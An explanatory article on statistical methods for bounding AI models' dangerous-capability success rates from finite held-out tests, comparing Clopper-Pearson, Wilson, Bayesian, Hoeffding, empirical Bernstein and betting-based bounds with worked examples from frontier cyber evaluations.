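# Finite-Sample Confidence Bounds from Held-Out Data in Dangerous-Capability Evaluation

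## What does a confidence bound on a dangerous capability claim?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding someone through the production of a pathogen. Developers and government institutes run these tests around the time of a model's release, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. Each test has a limited number of tasks. A confidence bound is a statistical limit, calculated from the results on those tasks, on how often the model would succeed at tasks of the same kind, with a stated chance of error.

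Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks in a cyber test, and its developer wants to report that the capability is absent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a similar case with fewer tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 new simulated attacks end to end, and the company took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the company's "critical capability level" for cyber, the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

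But a model that has the capability can also produce a run of failures. One that succeeds on 1% of such tasks will fail 100 in a row with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. No finite number of failures can show that the capability is absent, so the developer has to make the weaker claim that the model's success rate $p$ is below some threshold $p_0$. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame the problem this way in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, and observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

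### Five things that fix the rate

The $p$ in the developer's claim is undefined until the developer has fixed the model, the configuration around it, the population of tasks, the scoring rule, and what counts as one trial. Changing any of these can change $p$ substantially.

Most obviously, a confidence bound applies to the model tested, and a zero for one model does not carry over to its successor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network for attack tests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Even applying a result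 to a later version of the same model is a matter of judgement. Outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind argued from its other evaluations that the final version was not materially more capable.

The configuration is everything fixed around the model in the test: the prompt, the tools, the agent code that runs the model in a loop, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the measured rates do not apply to the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, concludes more generally that a score belongs to a whole configuration, and that a claim about the model alone requires testing each model in several configurations.

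How much the task population matters is plain from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's report on tests with real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. An equal mix of the four tiers would give a rate of 33%, and a population of Elite challenges alone would have yielded no successes. (The model also did better on Hard than on Medium, so the names of the tiers are a poor guide to what is hard for a model.)

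A person or an automated judge must then decide what counts as a success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older cyber set, but it used unintended shortcuts on two of them. The company's experts counted both because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. A stricter rule would have given 9 of 12. When a second AI model does the scoring, the choice of judge can matter as much. On one benchmark of web agents, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

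The last element is the trial, which might be a single attempt or a whole challenge with all the attempts allowed on it. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and called it solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. Real agents show the same effect on a smaller scale. In Huang's comparison, allowing four attempts instead of one raised scores on a benchmark of customer-service tasks by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

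With the five in place, the definition is short. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, describe a test as a chain: draw an item from a distribution, let the model respond, with whatever randomness it has, and let a judge turn the response into an outcome. Write $D$ for the task population and $q(t)$ for the chance that the model, in its stated configuration, succeeds on task $t$ by the stated scoring rule. The capability rate is then

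$$p = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[\,q(t)\,],$$

the probability of success on a task drawn from $D$.

The rate $p$ is an average, so a rate of 1% could belong to a model with a 1% chance of success on every task, or to a model that always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who wants that one task can rely on the second model. Testing cannot, in general, rule out such pockets of reliable success. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that for broad classes of models, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot certify that a property holds on every task of a large structured family, because the exceptions may all be among the untested tasks. A bound on $p$ limits the share of $D$ that these pockets can occupy, but it doesn't identify where they are.

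### Upper bounds, lower bounds and coverage

An upper bound $U$ is a number computed from the test results that is meant to lie at or above $p$, and a lower bound $L$ is meant to lie at or below it. Since the results vary from one run of the test to the next, so do the bounds, and sometimes they will be wrong. Coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the whole procedure, that the reported bound is true. For an upper bound with an allowed error chance of $\delta$, the requirement is

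$$\Pr(p \le U) \ge 1-\delta,$$

which is the form in which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI judges with guaranteed error rates, states and proves it for the Clopper-Pearson bound. That is the exact bound on a success probability, and it comes from inverting binomial tests. For 0 successes in 100 independent trials it gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95%. So the developer in the opening case may report, at 95% confidence, that the model succeeds on fewer than 3% of such tasks.

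When no attempts succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for harmful text, where the exact method returned only the trivial lower bound when sampling found no harmful outputs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy were independent, its 12 successes give a 95% lower bound of 78% on its chance of solving that range in one run, while the upper bound is 100%. These bounds apply to a single simulated network.

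Some bounds have their stated coverage only in the limit of very large samples. Statisticians call these asymptotically valid, and the textbook example takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds a margin from the normal curve:

$$U = \hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

With no successes, $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero, so the formula returns an upper bound of zero. A model whose true rate is 1% will score 0 out of 100 in 37% of tests, and each time the formula will give a false bound, so a nominal 95% bound has a coverage of 63%. A finite-sample valid bound has at least its stated coverage at the evaluator's actual sample size. At a true rate of 1% and 100 tasks, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is never false, since the smallest value it can take is 2.95%. This difference matters in safety testing because the hoped-for result is zero or close to it, and the formula's bound is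 unreliable there.

### Which mistake costs what

A false upper bound lies below the true rate. It makes a model look safer than it is, and a developer who relies on it may release a dangerous model. A false lower bound lies above the true rate and can lead a developer to restrict or withhold a model that was safe enough. A decision to release therefore needs a trustworthy upper bound, and a finding that a model is dangerous needs a trustworthy lower one. An evaluator can use a different error chance for each bound.

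Companies' rules already reflect the difference, mostly without the statistics. If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its policy is to label the model accordingly and apply mitigations, which places the burden of proof on the claim of safety. OpenAI took a similar position in August 2026 on its then unreleased Astra model, writing that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the top cyber threshold in its safety framework. The following month, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, this time because testing had demonstrated the capability. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests before the classification, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for them.

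Successes can show that a model is capable of a task without any estimate of its success rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls demonstrated capabilities a "lower bound" in the sense that a system can do at least what it has already done. This use of the term is looser than the statistical one. A single success in 1,000 trials proves that the model can succeed, but the exact 95% lower bound on its success rate is only about 0.005%.

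### What the 95% refers to

In Wu and colleagues' definition, the model is fixed and the probability comes from the randomness in the evaluation, in both the choice of tasks and the sampling of the model's outputs. The 95% in "a 95% upper bound of 2.95%" therefore describes how often the procedure gives a true bound. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 2.95%, because once the developer has the bound, the rate is either below it or it isn't.

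The two readings can differ widely. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models on 100 tasks each, and the dangerous models have a true success rate of 3% while the rest have a rate of zero. A dangerous model scores 0 out of 100 with probability $0.97^{100}$, about 4.8%. Its 95% upper bound is then 2.95%, which is false, but the bound fails only in these cases, so the procedure meets its 95% guarantee. If 900 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, about 43 of them will score zero, alongside all 100 harmless ones, so 30% of the models that score zero are dangerous. If only 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the share falls to about 1 in 2,000. A model that scores zero has the same bound in both cases, but the probability that it is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models were to begin with, which its test result does not show. Anyone who wants a probability that a particular model is safe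 has to supply a prior judgement and defend it.

### Tuning tasks and held-out tasks

Evaluators usually try several prompts, add tools and fix the agent code, because they can learn little about what a model could do from a failure caused by poor setup. This work is called elicitation, and the tasks used for it form the tuning set, which some evaluators call the dev set. The held-out set consists of the tasks they set aside during elicitation and use only for the final reported result. For example, a developer with 160 tasks might tune on 60, freeze the configuration, and then run the other 100. Because nobody used those 100 results to choose the configuration, the 100 tasks can be treated as fresh draws when evaluating it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a similar condition for benchmarks of predictive models, namely that the evaluation data be independent of the model under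 test. In capability testing, the data must also be independent of the prompt and the tools.

Evaluators can also keep the tasks from the developer altogether. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced such a programme in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes its datasets as sequestered so that the test questions cannot leak into the training data.

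In its second sense, independence means that, once the rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of another. Exchangeability is weaker and requires only that every reordering of the results be equally probable. Suppose the server that hosts the agent's tools is down on half of all days, and the evaluator runs all 100 tasks on one day. The trials can be exchangeable, since their order carries no information, but they are far from independent, because every task fails when the server is down and 100 failures then give little more evidence than one. The binomial calculation behind the 2.95% figure requires independence. A list of tasks does not guarantee either property. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, counts treating test items as exchangeable among the modelling choices an evaluator makes, knowingly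 or not.

### These questions, or questions like these

The word "rate" is still ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. In the notation above, for a benchmark with tasks $t_1,\dots,t_n$, benchmark accuracy is the average of $q(t_1),\dots,q(t_n)$, and generalized accuracy is $p$.

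The two call for different error margins. If an evaluator draws $n$ tasks independently and runs each of them $m$ times, again independently, the variance of the average score as an estimate of $p$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[q(t)]}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(t)(1-q(t))]}{nm}.$$

The first term comes from which tasks happened to be in the test, and the second from the model's inconsistency on a given task. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only the second term counts. Suppose a model with $p = 10\%$ is tested on 100 tasks. If it has a 10% chance of solving each task, going from one run per task to ten cuts the standard error from 3 percentage points to about 0.95. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, the standard error stays at 3 points regardless of the number of runs.

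Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the usual margin, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions) but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

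The publication also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which have long been familiar in other fields. The simplest such model sets the log-odds of success equal to the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Fitting all the systems together gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions. The model also separates variance within questions from variance between them. The tested systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Their results on the table problems were more consistent within each question, but varied more between questions, than their results on the logical arguments.

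For dangerous capabilities, the approach has a limit that does not show up on those benchmarks. When a system fails every task, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated ability falls, so the standard estimate diverges to minus infinity. Any finite estimate then comes from the assumptions about ability, so the exact binomial bound is safer to use.

A safety claim usually needs generalized accuracy because attackers choose their own targets. If the model in the opening case gives the same answer every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 0%, but this is compatible with a rate of nearly 3% on similar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro likewise solved none of its 13 challenges in at least 10 attempts at each. That is at least 130 failures, but on only 13 tasks. Even if those tasks were drawn at random from some population of attacks, the exact 95% upper bound on the share the model could solve would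 be 21%. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the tested items are the ones that matter, as when a company wants to know whether a model can break into the company's network.

A result generalizes only to the population its tasks were drawn from, and most test sets weren't drawn from one. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, is unusually explicit about this limit. Its reported score is a census of a locked bank of tasks, with no sampling error, and its intervals treat the bank as one output of the process that generated it. The designers created that process themselves, so they make no claim about business tasks in the world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes the same point about cyber tests: a system that gets 60% on a question set should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from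 it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that adding more questions doesn't solve this, because it increases precision only within the operation already tested. To extrapolate to professional work, the paper proposes sampling outside tasks by a written rule and scoring them against independently prepared criteria. The developer with 100 failures would have had to write down which cyber tasks count, and how to draw them, before the first run.

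## How is an exact bound computed from test results?

The developer whose model failed all 100 cyber tasks needs the highest success rate that is still compatible with those failures. If the tasks are independent draws and each ends in a pass or a fail, the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and for any assumed rate $p$ the chance of seeing at most $x$ successes is

$$\Pr_p(X\le x)=\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

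The same formula applies to a classifier's errors on fresh examples. Langford (2005) derives the bound for that case in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* and remarks that independence of the draws is the only assumption a tester cannot verify.

### Inverting a binomial test

Suppose someone suggests that the model's true rate is 5%. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would have a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so an evaluator who tolerates an error chance of $\delta=5\%$ can reject the suggestion. A suggested rate of 2% survives, since it would produce 100 failures 13% of the time. The upper bound is the largest rate that survives this test:

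$$U(x)=\max\{p:\Pr_p(X\le x)\ge\delta\}.$$

Statisticians call this inverting the test, and Clopper and Pearson published the construction in 1934.

The surviving rates form one unbroken range from zero to $U$. We can model each trial as a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 that succeeds if the number is below $p$. Raising $p$ can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so for $x<n$, $\Pr_p(X\le x)$ falls continuously as $p$ rises, and the bound is the rate at which it equals $\delta$. For $x=n$, this probability is 1 at every rate, so the bound is 1.

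To prove coverage, fix the true rate $p$. The bound is false when $U(X)<p$, which happens when the observed count $x$ satisfies $\Pr_p(X\le x)<\delta$. Let $x^*$ be the largest count that satisfies this inequality. All smaller counts satisfy it too, so the bound is false exactly when $X\le x^*$, which has probability $\Pr_p(X\le x^*)<\delta$. If no count satisfies it, the bound is never false. The proof holds even when $n$ is small or $p$ is close to zero.

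Software can compute $U$ directly as the $1-\delta$ quantile of the Beta$(x+1,\,n-x)$ distribution. This is the distribution of the $(x+1)$-th smallest of the $n$ random numbers, which is at least $p$ exactly when at most $x$ of them lie below $p$.

For a lower bound, the evaluator asks instead how probable so many successes would be:

$$L(x)=\min\{p:\Pr_p(X\ge x)\ge\delta\},$$

with $L(0)=0$. This is the upper bound with successes and failures exchanged, $L(x)=1-U(n-x)$, so the same proof covers it. As a quantile, it is the $\delta$ point of Beta$(x,\,n-x+1)$.

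### Zero successes and three successes

With no successes the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to $\delta$ gives

$$U(0)=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

With no successes on 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{0.01}=2.95\%$. The inequality $1-e^{-a}\le a$ gives a simpler approximation, $U(0)\le\ln(1/\delta)/n$. Since $\ln 20$ is 2.996, the 95% bound after $n$ straight failures is just under $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three". The rule is slightly cautious. For Gemini 3 Pro's 13 unsolved challenges, it gives 23%, while the exact formula gives 21%.

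Now suppose the model solves 3 of the 100 tasks. A success rate of 5% would produce three or fewer successes 26% of the time, so it is not ruled out. A rate of 10% would do so only 0.8% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff, so it is ruled out. The probability falls to 5% at a rate of 7.57%, where the chances of exactly zero, one, two and three successes are 0.04%, 0.31%, 1.27% and 3.39%, which add up to about 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 7.6%. The same calculation for three or more successes gives a 95% lower bound of 0.82%. Each bound fails with probability at most 5%, so by the union bound (the chance of either error is at most the sum of their chances) both hold with probability at least 90%.

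A single success raises the bound sharply. If the developer with 100 failures runs one more task and the model solves it, the bound rises from 2.95% to 4.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* plots the bounds on one model's rate of harmful output and shows similar jumps. Each harmful sample pushed the interval up, and the interval then narrowed as harmless samples accumulated.

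Statistical software usually returns a two-sided interval, which splits the error chance equally between the two ends. For 0 of 100 at 95%, the upper end is $1-0.025^{0.01}=3.62\%$, which is valid but needlessly high for a developer making only a safety claim. The upper end of a 90% two-sided interval gives the one-sided 95% bound of 2.95%.

### What the normal approximation does in small tests

The textbook normal formula fails most obviously at 0 of 100, where it gives a zero-width interval, but it is also unreliable when there are a few successes. At 3 of 100, the one-sided formula gives an upper bound of 5.8%. A model with a true rate just above 5.8% has a 16% chance of three or fewer successes, and in those cases the bound falls below the true rate. The nominal 95% bound therefore has 84% coverage at that rate.

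More data does not reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports the exact coverage of the 95% normal interval at a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises with the number of trials to 94.5% at $n=591$, then drops to 79.2% at $n=592$. After one success, the interval's upper limit is about $2.96/n$. At 592 trials this limit falls below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one success. The paper also shows that for any fixed $n$, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

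In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated language-model tests to measure how often several kinds of confidence interval contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. On every test, they computed each kind of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

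At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The bootstrap resamples the observed results 10,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the resampled averages. If all 100 results are failures, every resample contains only failures, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as the normal interval does. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, normal intervals for some models shrank to a point and others extended below 0 or above 1.

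Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson score interval and a Bayesian interval. They don't recommend Clopper-Pearson, despite its guarantee, because they consider it too wide in practice. That advice should be reconsidered for dangerous capabilities, because a safety claim has to meet different criteria from those used in their simulations.

### The Bayesian case, and the reply to it

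The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the updated distribution is Beta$(1+x,\,1+n-x)$. Its quantiles give a credible interval, which contains the true rate with the stated probability, given the prior. Bowyer and colleagues argue that this approach extends easily to clustered questions, comparisons of two models, and scores that are not simple averages, where classical alternatives are missing or hard to use. It also allows direct probability statements, such as how likely it is that one model is better than another. They respond to the objection that priors are arbitrary by arguing that a flat prior lets the test results determine the interval, and that their intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation when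 the prior was wrong.

The classical reply is that these coverage figures are averages over many true rates. If the true rates are drawn from the prior, a 95% credible interval must cover them 95% of the time on average. The main simulation draws its rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so the method was guaranteed to reach that average. Coverage can still be much lower at particular rates. Rates below 1% matter most to a developer whose model has failed every task, but only one in a hundred of the uniform draws falls in that range, so poor coverage there would barely lower the average.

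The paper includes checks with mismatched priors and with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. Since the intervals treat successes and failures alike, the 95% case also tests them at 5%. The fixed-rate checks don't cover 1% or 0.1%.

How much this matters depends on the prior and on which bound the evaluator wants. Comparing the Beta distributions shows that a uniform prior gives the same upper bound as Clopper-Pearson with one extra, imaginary failure. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the bound is 2.92% instead of 2.95%, a negligible difference. The lower bound is the same as Clopper-Pearson with one imaginary success, which is a more serious problem. After 100 failures, the 95% lower credible bound is 0.05%, but a model that cannot do the task has a true success rate of zero, so its lower bound is false in every test.

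The Jeffreys prior, Beta$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its upper bound for 0 of 100 is about 1.9%. A model with a true rate of 2% fails all 100 tasks 13% of the time, and the bound is false whenever that happens. Brown and colleagues, who recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples, noticed the dip in coverage. For zero successes, they replace the Jeffreys upper limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the total error chance of the two-sided interval.

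A Bayesian can fairly answer that an evaluator with good reason to hold a prior should use it. But the prior then becomes part of the safety case, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about it. With the exact bound, they can still agree on the procedure's error rate.

### Wilson intervals and the price of exactness

Wilson's interval also inverts a test, but with a normal approximation in place of the binomial sum. It keeps every rate $p$ for which the observed rate lies within $z$ standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate $p$, not from the observed rate $\hat p$. This one change prevents the collapse at zero. Solving the resulting quadratic gives the upper bound

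$$U_W=\frac{x+z^2/2+z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}}{n+z^2},$$

with $z=1.645$ for a one-sided 95% bound. It gives 2.6% for 0 of 100 and 7.3% for 3 of 100, a little below the exact 2.95% and 7.6%.

Wilson's bounds are tighter than the exact ones because they don't guarantee an error chance of at most 5%. A model with a true rate of 2.7% fails all 100 tasks 6.5% of the time, and Wilson's upper bound of 2.6% is then wrong. The excess error is larger for the lower bound. After one success in 100 tasks, Wilson's lower bound is 0.22%, while the exact one is 0.05%. A model with a true rate of 0.2% gets at least one success in 18% of tests, and Wilson's bound then wrongly puts its rate above 0.2%. Brown and colleagues report the same weakness in the two-sided 95% interval, whose coverage in large samples dips to 83.8% when the true rate is near $0.18/n$. The interval's average coverage is still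 close to 95%, so it performs well in simulations that spread the true rate evenly.

The exact bound errs in the other direction because success counts are whole numbers. With 100 tasks, its three lowest possible values are 2.95%, 4.66% and 6.16%. If the true rate is 3%, the bound falls below it only when there are no successes, and coverage is 95.2%. At 4.6%, the bound is still too low only at zero successes, which are now rarer, so coverage rises to 99.1%. At 4.7%, one success also gives a bound that is too low, and coverage drops back to 95.2%. Coverage never goes below 95%, but it is higher at most rates, which is why critics call the method conservative. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage of at least the nominal level at every rate.

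A safety claim needs guaranteed coverage, and when a model fails every task, the exact bound is as low as that guarantee allows. Suppose another rule reported an upper bound of 2.5% for 0 successes in 100 tasks, below the exact bound of 2.95%. A model with a true success rate of 2.6% would fail all 100 tasks 7.2% of the time, and the rule's bound would be wrong each time. That error rate exceeds the 5% allowed, so any fixed rule with guaranteed 95% coverage must report at least 2.95% for 0 of 100. The same reasoning applies to higher success counts, provided the rule's upper bound never falls as successes rise. Much of the excess width found in simulations of Clopper-Pearson comes from its two-sided form, which allots half the allowed error to a lower limit that is almost never wrong when the true rate is near zero.

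Critics who want narrower intervals would often do better to run more trials than to switch methods. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares the normal, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals (the last a simplified relative of Wilson's) and measures their precision relative to the rate. At a given sample size, the four perform somewhat similarly when coverage and relative precision are considered together. An upper bound of 7.6% on an observed rate of 3% is imprecise whichever of these methods is used.

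### Scores between 0 and 1

Many evaluations give partial credit, for instance for the fraction of an attack that the model completes, so each task gets a score between 0 and 1. Repeated attempts also produce such scores. If the model attempts each task ten times, the task's score is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the average score over the task population is the capability rate $p$. A binomial calculation on the total number of attempts would be wrong, because attempts at the same task are not independent draws from that population. But the task scores $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent if the tasks are, and several finite-sample bounds on their mean require little more than independence and scores between 0 and 1.

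#### The relative-entropy bound

Chernoff's method bounds the chance of a low average score without knowing the distribution of scores. For any $\lambda>0$, the event that the average $\bar X$ is at most $a$ is the same as the event that $e^{-\lambda\sum X_i}$ is at least $e^{-\lambda na}$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold, so

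$$\Pr(\bar X\le a)\le e^{\lambda na}\,\mathbb E\!\left[e^{-\lambda\sum X_i}\right]\le\left[e^{\lambda a}\left(1-p+pe^{-\lambda}\right)\right]^n.$$

The second step uses independence and the convexity of the exponential. Among all scores with mean $p$, the pass-fail kind makes the right-hand side largest, so a bound that holds for pass-fail scores holds for partial credit too. Choosing the best $\lambda$ when $a<p$ gives

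$$\Pr(\bar X\le a)\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(a\|p)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(a\|p)=a\ln\frac ap+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) collects the original theorems and their proofs. Inverting the inequality as before gives the upper bound, which is the largest $p\ge\bar X$ for which $n\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar X\|p)\le\ln(1/\delta)$. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this bound as a relaxation of Clopper-Pearson, since it replaces the exact binomial tail with an exponential estimate.

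When every score is zero, the relaxation doesn't loosen the bound. The divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$, so the condition becomes $(1-p)^n\ge\delta$ and the bound is again 2.95%. For an average score of 3% over 100 tasks, the relaxed bound is 9.1%, compared with the exact 7.6% for pass-fail results.

#### Hoeffding's inequality

The divergence is always at least $2(p-a)^2$. Putting this simpler expression in its place gives Hoeffding's bound,

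$$U=\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 tasks at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 12.2 percentage points whatever the scores. If a model succeeds on none of the 100 tasks, the upper bound is therefore 12.2%, four times the relative-entropy bound on the same data. The bound is this loose because the formula allows for the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1, that of a fair coin toss, and the real variance is far smaller when the average score is near zero.

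The loss is modest in the middle of the range. For a classifier with 38 errors in 100, Langford gets a two-sided 90% interval of 26% to 50% from this formula and 30% to 47% from the exact method. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* puts the relative-entropy margin at roughly $\sqrt{4\bar X(1-\bar X)}$ times Hoeffding's, but this approximation understates the margin at low rates. For 3 errors in 100, it predicts a margin about a third as wide as Hoeffding's, while the actual margin is half as wide.

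#### The empirical Bernstein bound

Neither of these two bounds makes use of how much the scores vary around their mean. Bernstein's inequality does, but it requires a known limit on the variance. Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gives a version with improved constants that estimates the variance from the data. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it, the upper bound is

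$$U=\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat v$ is the sample variance with divisor $n-1$. The 2 inside the logarithm pays for two chances of error, one in bounding the variance and one in bounding the mean.

The last term loosens the bound most in small evaluations. With 100 tasks, it adds 8.7 percentage points even if all the scores are identical. So the bound for 0 of 100 is 8.7%, and for 3 of 100 it is 16.4%, worse than Hoeffding's 15.2%. With 1,000 tasks, the term shrinks to 0.9 points and the method becomes useful for scores that vary little.

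#### Betting against a candidate rate

The least familiar of the four methods can give the tightest bound when many tasks earn small partial scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, treat each candidate rate $m$ as the odds in a game. A bettor who thinks the true rate is below $m$ starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it on each score in turn. After $n$ scores the capital is

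$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i<\frac1{1-m}.$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier scores but not on $X_i$ or later ones. A score below $m$ increases the capital and a score above $m$ reduces it. If $m$ is the true rate, each factor has an expected value of 1 regardless of the earlier scores, so the expected final capital is also 1. By Markov's inequality, the final capital then reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The evaluator may therefore exclude any $m$ for which the final capital reaches $1/\delta$. For a 95% bound, this threshold is 20, and the true rate is excluded at most 5% of the time.

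In practice the procedure for an upper bound is:

1. Fix a cap $c$ below 1 (the paper suggests ½ or ¾) and a staking rule, before seeing any scores.
2. For each $m$ on a fine grid from 0 to 1, start with a capital of 1 and go through the scores in order, multiplying by $1-\lambda_i(X_i-m)$.
3. Report the largest $m$ whose final capital is below $1/\delta$, rounded up to the next grid point.

For a fixed number of scores, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend larger stakes when the scores so far have varied little. Adapted to a one-sided bound, their rule is

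$$\lambda_i=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma^2_{i-1}}},\ \frac{c}{1-m}\right\},\qquad \hat\sigma_t^2=\frac{\tfrac14+\sum_{j\le t}(X_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{t+1},\qquad \hat\mu_t=\frac{\tfrac12+\sum_{j\le t}X_j}{t+1}.$$

The added ¼ and ½ stabilize the early estimates. For a two-sided interval, the bettor splits the starting capital between this game and one that bets on higher scores.

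Without the cap, the bettor could stake almost everything each time by setting $\lambda_i$ close to $1/(1-m)$. In the case of 100 zeros, each failure would then multiply the capital by nearly $1/(1-m)$, and the capital would reach 20 when $(1-m)^{100}=0.05$, which again gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. But a single full success would leave the bettor with almost nothing and the evaluator with a bound near 100%. With $c=¾$, the bettor keeps at least a quarter of the capital after any one success, but the bound for 0 of 100 rises to 3.9%. With $c=½$, it rises to 5.7%.

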